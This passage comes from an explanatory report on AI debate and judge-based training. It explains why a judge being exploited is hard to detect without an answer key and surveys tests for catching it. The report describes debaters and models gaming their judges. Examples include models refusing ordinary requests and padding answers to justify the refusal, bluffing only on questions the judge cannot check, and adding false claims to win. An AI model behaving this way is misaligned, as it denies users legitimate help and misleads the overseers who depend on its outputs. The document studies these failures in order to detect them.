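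People's reported confidence could help developers decide which human verdicts to use. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Using only those confident verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of the total. *Cognitive Science* lists weighting verdicts by confidence, pooling them, and letting raters talk first as open questions for training. The answers may change once debaters are trained, because a reward based on confident verdicts would also encourage debaters to make people overconfident.

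Using people for every verdict would cost too much. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per training step, so at that rate human judging for 100 steps would take 12,800 hours and cost about $230,000. A language-model judge would cost about $250. Debates about mathematics would also need judges with more expertise, who charge more.

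Developers are therefore likely to use people for a small sample of debates, or to train a language model to predict human verdicts. A model that predicts them accurately would reproduce human biases along with human judgment. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a theoretical proposal to reduce, but not eliminate, the effect of such errors through the design of the debate. This includes when to consult a person, whether to use counterarguments, and how to train the judges.

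## Why exploitation is harder to notice when there is no answer key

Researchers noticed most of the exploitation described so far by comparing verdicts with an answer key. But debate is meant for questions without a key, since developers who had one could train on it directly. Kenton and colleagues' examples are summaries of long documents, open-ended research and judgments about values. They used mathematics as a stand-in to measure what went wrong, and Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic for the same reason. Arcadia Alignment worry that on hard-to-verify questions, models will improve faster at being compelling than at being accurate. Developers wouldn't see this in the usual training records.

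### Two runs that look the same

With an answer key, developers can see exploitation when the reward rises while accuracy or MCC falls. Without one, they still have the reward, the win rate and the judge's written reasons, but all three come from the judge, so none is independent evidence that the judge is right.

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and the judge accepts exactly those 50. After training, the judge accepts 90. This invented table shows two ways that could happen.

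| | Before training | The answers improved | The proposer exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Critic's average reward | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right answers | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Without a key, developers see only the first three rows, and there the last two columns are identical. In general,

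$$\text{acceptance rate} = q \times \text{TPR} + (1 - q) \times \text{FPR}$$

where q is the share of answers that are right, and TPR and FPR are, as before, the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Developers know the acceptance rate and none of the three quantities on the right, so many combinations fit what they see.

A falling acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the critic may have learned either to find real mistakes or to make the judge reject good answers.

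Without an answer key, the judge's reasons help a little in detecting exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the judge's evaluations became much shorter, which anyone could notice. But evaluations might also shrink because the answers had become clearer. And a judge can give detailed reasons for a wrong verdict, as it did when it retraced the faulty solution to the problem about the secretary's letters and approved it.

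### When to stop training

Developers with an answer key can measure accuracy at intervals and keep the most accurate version of the model. Without one, they might keep the version with the highest reward. In the runs without a critic, they would then have kept a version from well after accuracy peaked, because the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

If the answers really are improving, as in the middle column of the table, a developer who stops early, when the judge accepts 70 answers, misses half of the improvement.

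Developers could borrow a stopping point from a similar task that has an answer key, but the right point depends heavily on the judge. In Wang's experiment, a small judge was fooled much sooner than a larger one. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts where quality peaks, but fitting it requires gold scores, which are missing here.

When accuracy levels off and stays level, as it did in the debate runs by Kenton and colleagues, it matters less when training stops. But they needed the answer key to see this. Someone using the same method on legal questions would have to assume that accuracy levelled off too, since a flat reward curve can't show that it did.

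### When style may be part of a good answer

Some questions have a right answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether a proposed drug will work. Exploitation still has a clear meaning for these questions, even if nobody can detect it at the time. On many philosophical and legal questions, and on questions of value, experts also disagree about what would make an answer right, so it is unclear which of a judge's preferences are biases.

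Two essays might address whether hospitals should consider age when they allocate scarce organs, one working through six objections in 2,000 words and the other arguing from a single principle in 400. A judge that prefers the longer essay may have a length bias, or it may be rewarding thoroughness, which is a virtue in an essay like this. A preference for an assured tone is no easier to classify, because assurance is misleading if the arguments are weak, but constant hedging can also misrepresent how strong a case is.

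In mathematics, researchers can settle such doubts by checking whether the longer solutions are correct more often. On the organ question they could ask people for ratings, but those may also reflect style. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares language-model judges with human ratings of speeches on controversial topics, and notes that a single score covers relevance, style, factuality and strength of argument. A judge could match such ratings closely and still reward style over substance, because the ratings may do so too.

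Research on self-preference ran into the same problem. Chen and colleagues could tell justified preferences from harmful ones only by using tasks with answer keys. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that another method, which used a third model's labels to control for quality, does not separate the two kinds of preference.

### Errors that show without the answer

Many faults in an argument are visible to someone who doesn't know the right conclusion, so the problem is less serious than it may sound. For example, the critics trained by Wells and colleagues called a solution correct and later called it incorrect, a contradiction that a reader can see without knowing any mathematics. A program can catch an invented quotation, and a logician can reject an inference without having a view on the conclusion.

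Chen and colleagues note that persuasive essays contain factual claims and logical steps that can be verified, even though their overall quality is a matter of judgment. *RLAC* uses an external validator to build such checks into training. A debate about organ allocation could include similar checks if the critic had to point to a false statistic or a contradiction instead of calling the argument unconvincing.

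Such checks would remove some of the crudest ways of winning. They wouldn't decide most contested questions, since two careful advocates can reach opposite conclusions without making any of these errors. The advocates may start from different premises or weigh the same facts differently. Debaters trained under such checks would still gain from using accurate but misleading quotations and leaving out inconvenient evidence.

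Checking an inference also usually takes a person or another language model, whose verdict may be wrong, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in debates on logic puzzles.

### Debates on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied debates on questions with no agreed answer. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and put each one to four models repeatedly and in different wordings. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

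Before a debate, one of the models read a description of the judge and chose a side. Each description was written to make the judge seem to disagree with the model. A model that put duty first, for instance, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. Without a description, they rarely argued against their own views.

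The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never played these characters. The researchers told it to be objective, so the experiment shows how the debaters tried to persuade a biased judge, but not whether flattering one would have worked. Still, these models already tended to choose positions to suit their audience before any debate training. Training against a judge with consistent moral views could strengthen that tendency, and there would be no answer key to help detect the change.

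Debaters won more often when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but a simpler explanation may be that the debaters' views matched the judge's. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Models trained on similar text are likely to share moral views, so a debater defending its own view may often be defending the judge's too. Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's beliefs beforehand, so they can't rule out this explanation.

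A second judge, GPT-5, compared individual arguments by the same model without knowing which ones matched the model's views. It rated the arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant, so the arguments that won debates were not the ones it rated higher. Without an answer key, the researchers could report that the judges disagreed but could not check which was closer to the truth.

### Hard legal cases

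Lawyers have long known that a judge may decide for the better advocate instead of the better case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this problem in language models using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which the researchers took as a sign that competent experts could disagree about the answer.

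Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judges (some of them the same model with different reasoning settings) then decided the cases, each time reading arguments by two different models. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would let each model win about half the time. They defined persuadability as the distance from that result:

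$$P = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, P is 0.25.

Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and between 63% and 91% in the most unequal pairings.

A low score could mean that a judge was reaching its own conclusions or that it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these explanations, neither of which needed an answer key. The first reversed the order of the parties. The second had the judge decide a case without any arguments, then showed it only an argument for the side it had ruled against.

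| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger reasoning budget) | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger reasoning budget) | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest average persuadability of all the judges, but these results suggest it mostly failed to weigh the arguments. Gemini's 11% may be just randomness. With no arguments to read, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases.

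Suttle and Lillis also tested whether the judges were responding to legal content or to rhetoric. They had two of the advocates each argue against a copy of itself, with one side having read the arguments from the real case. The better-informed side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though only one of the differences was statistically significant by itself. Content therefore seems to matter, but they say they can't tell how much of the judges' persuadability comes from it.

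The judges also differed in how they responded to thoroughness. When one side made more separate points than the other, a small Qwen model with reasoning turned on chose that side 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget chose it 43% of the time. At least one of these preferences might be a bias, but the data don't show which.

Human experts didn't provide a clear standard either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on 100, hardly more than the 90 or so expected from guessing. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it least persuasive. The model judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the two graduates agreed too little for their rankings to establish that.

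Suttle and Lillis don't think there is a correct amount of persuadability, and they call how much is too much "ultimately a political question". According to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026), they want persuadability to become a standard measure for AI systems in legal use. Developers could also use it to compare judges before debate training. The measure would show how much a judge rewards better advocacy, but not whether the better advocate deserved to win.

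### Training without an answer key

Neither study trained its debaters. No published experiment seems to have trained opposing debaters on contested questions and then tested whether they learned to exploit the judge. A few related experiments train models to argue or persuade without an answer key.

*InspireDebate* (2025) describes debaters trained with direct preference optimization, the method Arnesen and colleagues adapted. An automatic system scores debate responses on several subjective and objective dimensions, and training favours the higher-scoring ones. A rising score could therefore come from better arguments or from a better fit to the scoring system. *ToMAP* (2025) describes persuaders trained by reinforcement learning on claims with two sides. They are rewarded mainly for persuasion and penalised for repetition and for arguments longer than 200 tokens. Like the word limit on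 critics, these penalties block known shortcuts, in this case two, but not others.

*SCOPE* (2026) uses self-play on open-ended tasks, without a debate. One copy of a model writes tasks based on a document, another copy attempts them, and a frozen judge scores the attempts and must also approve the tasks. When the researchers removed the approval requirement, the task-writer produced generic tasks unrelated to the document. This exploitation was easy to see without an answer key because anyone could compare the tasks with the document.

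The closest evidence about persuasion comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

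There is no single right way to sell a camera. But each message was based on a product description, a biography or a news article, so El and Zou could use GPT-4o to look for claims that the source didn't support. Human evaluators validated GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
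| Sales | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Some of the increases are tiny. Llama, for example, wrote only three or four more sales pitches with false claims across about 1,000 test products. The rise for Qwen's social media posts, from roughly 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

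Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Anyone who saw only the audience's choices, simulated or human, would have concluded that the pitches had simply improved. Most of them probably had, since 97% contained no detected false claim. Only a comparison with the source texts revealed the false claims in the other 3%.

These messages competed without answering each other, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an opponent could point out a false claim.

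### Testing for exploitation without an answer key

Developers without an answer key can still test the judge and the debaters. These tests are more informative when repeated throughout training, because a change over time is easier to interpret than a single result. Results can also be misleading if debaters behave differently on questions that developers can check.

#### Editing the style

One test is to rewrite the debaters' texts in plain prose of a fixed length, keeping the content, and have the judge evaluate them again. Suppose rewriting lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 50% to 48% for answers from early in training, but from 90% to 60% for answers from late in training. Much of the apparent improvement then depends on style. The early answers serve as a baseline because any rewording changes some verdicts.

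Rewriting the arguments catches padding, emphatic formatting and a confident tone, but it misses anything that survives the rewrite, such as selective evidence or the ordinary-looking mistakes that Wang's judges came to accept. Rewriting may also remove a qualification or make an argument harder to follow, and on a question of value it isn't obvious that a judge should ignore those changes.

Developers can apply the test directly to contested questions, so debaters can't pass it by behaving well only on checkable ones. But if developers made the rewritten version part of the reward, training would favour whatever kinds of persuasion survive rewriting.

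#### Asking an unrelated judge

Developers can also use a second judge that played no part in training, as Arnesen and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But there is now direct evidence that the same trick can work on both judges.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended requests, using small judges for training and a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, their scores rose almost to the maximum while the large judge's scores eventually fell, which showed that the models were exploiting the small judges.

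When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose, as they would if the model had improved. But the researchers read the outputs and found that the model was refusing ordinary requests and adding text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Models built on the other two starting points scored lower on that test, so the strategy didn't always work there.

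The relationship between the judges seems to affect whether tricks that work on one also work on the other. The small reasoning judges had learned from the large judge's reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges without it, the resulting tricks no longer worked on the large judge. A second judge should therefore share as little training with the first as possible, but this may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 had no such direct link and was still fooled.

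Developers can test debaters with a second judge on contested questions too, so behaving well on checkable questions doesn't help debaters pass. But if the two judges disagree about a moral question, as Claude and GPT-5 seemed to in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, developers can't tell from the test which judge to trust.

#### Mixing in questions with known answers

Developers can include some questions that have a key and use them only for measurement. These give estimates of TPR and FPR, and rearranging the earlier formula then gives the share of right answers on the other questions:

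$$q = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The estimate depends on the assumption that the judge has the same error rates on the control questions and the contested ones. Suppose that on the control questions the judge accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so that TPR is 1 and FPR is 0. If it accepts 90% of answers to the contested questions, the formula gives an estimate that 90% of them are right. But if its FPR on the contested questions is actually 0.8 and its TPR is still 1, only 50% are right.

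Judges probably make more errors on contested questions. Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and another model got it right, Qwen still preferred its own answer 86% of the time, even though it was usually an accurate judge. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem. Control questions that a judge can solve will therefore overstate its reliability on questions it can't solve.

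Of these tests, the one that uses control questions with an answer key is the most vulnerable to debaters that behave differently on checkable questions. Debaters can learn to do this without knowing about the test. Training rewards correct arithmetic if the judge can verify it, but rewards whatever sounds convincing about ethics if the judge can't verify those claims. One model can learn both habits because the two kinds of question are easy to tell apart. The difference would probably grow if developers also used the key to set the reward on the control questions.

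Habits learned on one kind of question do tend to spread to others, though. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on smaller datasets, learning to convince the judge carried over well to new mathematics problems. A debater that learns to bluff on legal questions may also start bluffing on control questions, where developers would notice. The best controls would look like the contested questions and be too hard for the judge to answer alone. A legal dispute that a higher court settled after the judge model's training data ended might work.

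#### Planting errors

Developers can also take an answer to a contested question and insert a specific fault, such as by reversing an inference or changing what a cited case decided. They know the fault is there even if they don't know the right answer. They then run the debate on both versions and see whether the judge treats them differently.

They need both versions because a critic that attacks everything will also attack the planted errors. In this invented example, each figure is out of 100 answers.

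| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies rejected | 70 | 80 |
| Originals rejected | 10 | 65 |
| Difference | 60 | 15 |

Someone who counted only the rejected copies would think that the debates had become better at exposing errors.

Testing with planted errors catches critics that condemn every answer and judges that have stopped checking. Its main limit is that planted errors may be cruder than those that training produces, because training favours mistakes that this particular judge overlooks, and a person inserting errors by hand doesn't know which those are. The test also can't assess arguments whose only defect is leaving out the strongest objection, unless someone plants that kind of omission.

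If developers trained a critic on the altered copies, it might learn to spot the planted errors, since an inserted sentence may not match the style of the text around it. The critic could then report those errors honestly and go on bluffing about everything else. Keeping the altered copies out of training removes the reward for doing this.

#### Reading the transcripts

Reading is the only one of these tests that can reveal a trick nobody thought to look for. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs to discover the strategy that had fooled their judges, and found it in all of them. They then rewrote the large judge's instructions to warn against the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it. Wells and colleagues also found their critics' last-turn reversals by reading.

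Readers are best at noticing conspicuous habits. They are likely to miss a subtle error in a field they don't know, and they may miss a manipulative style, as most participants in the detective-story debates did. On contested questions, they may also be quicker to see manipulation in arguments they disagree with. Mixing early and late transcripts and hiding which is which, as Radhakrishnan did, keeps readers from finding a change just because they expect one, but it doesn't reduce the influence of their moral or political views.

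Developers who read debates to look for exploitation have to include contested questions in their sample. If they read mostly debates on checkable questions, because they can tell who was right, they would miss debaters that argue honestly on those questions and bluff on others. If developers penalise the tricks they find, training may also replace those tricks with ones that are harder to see.
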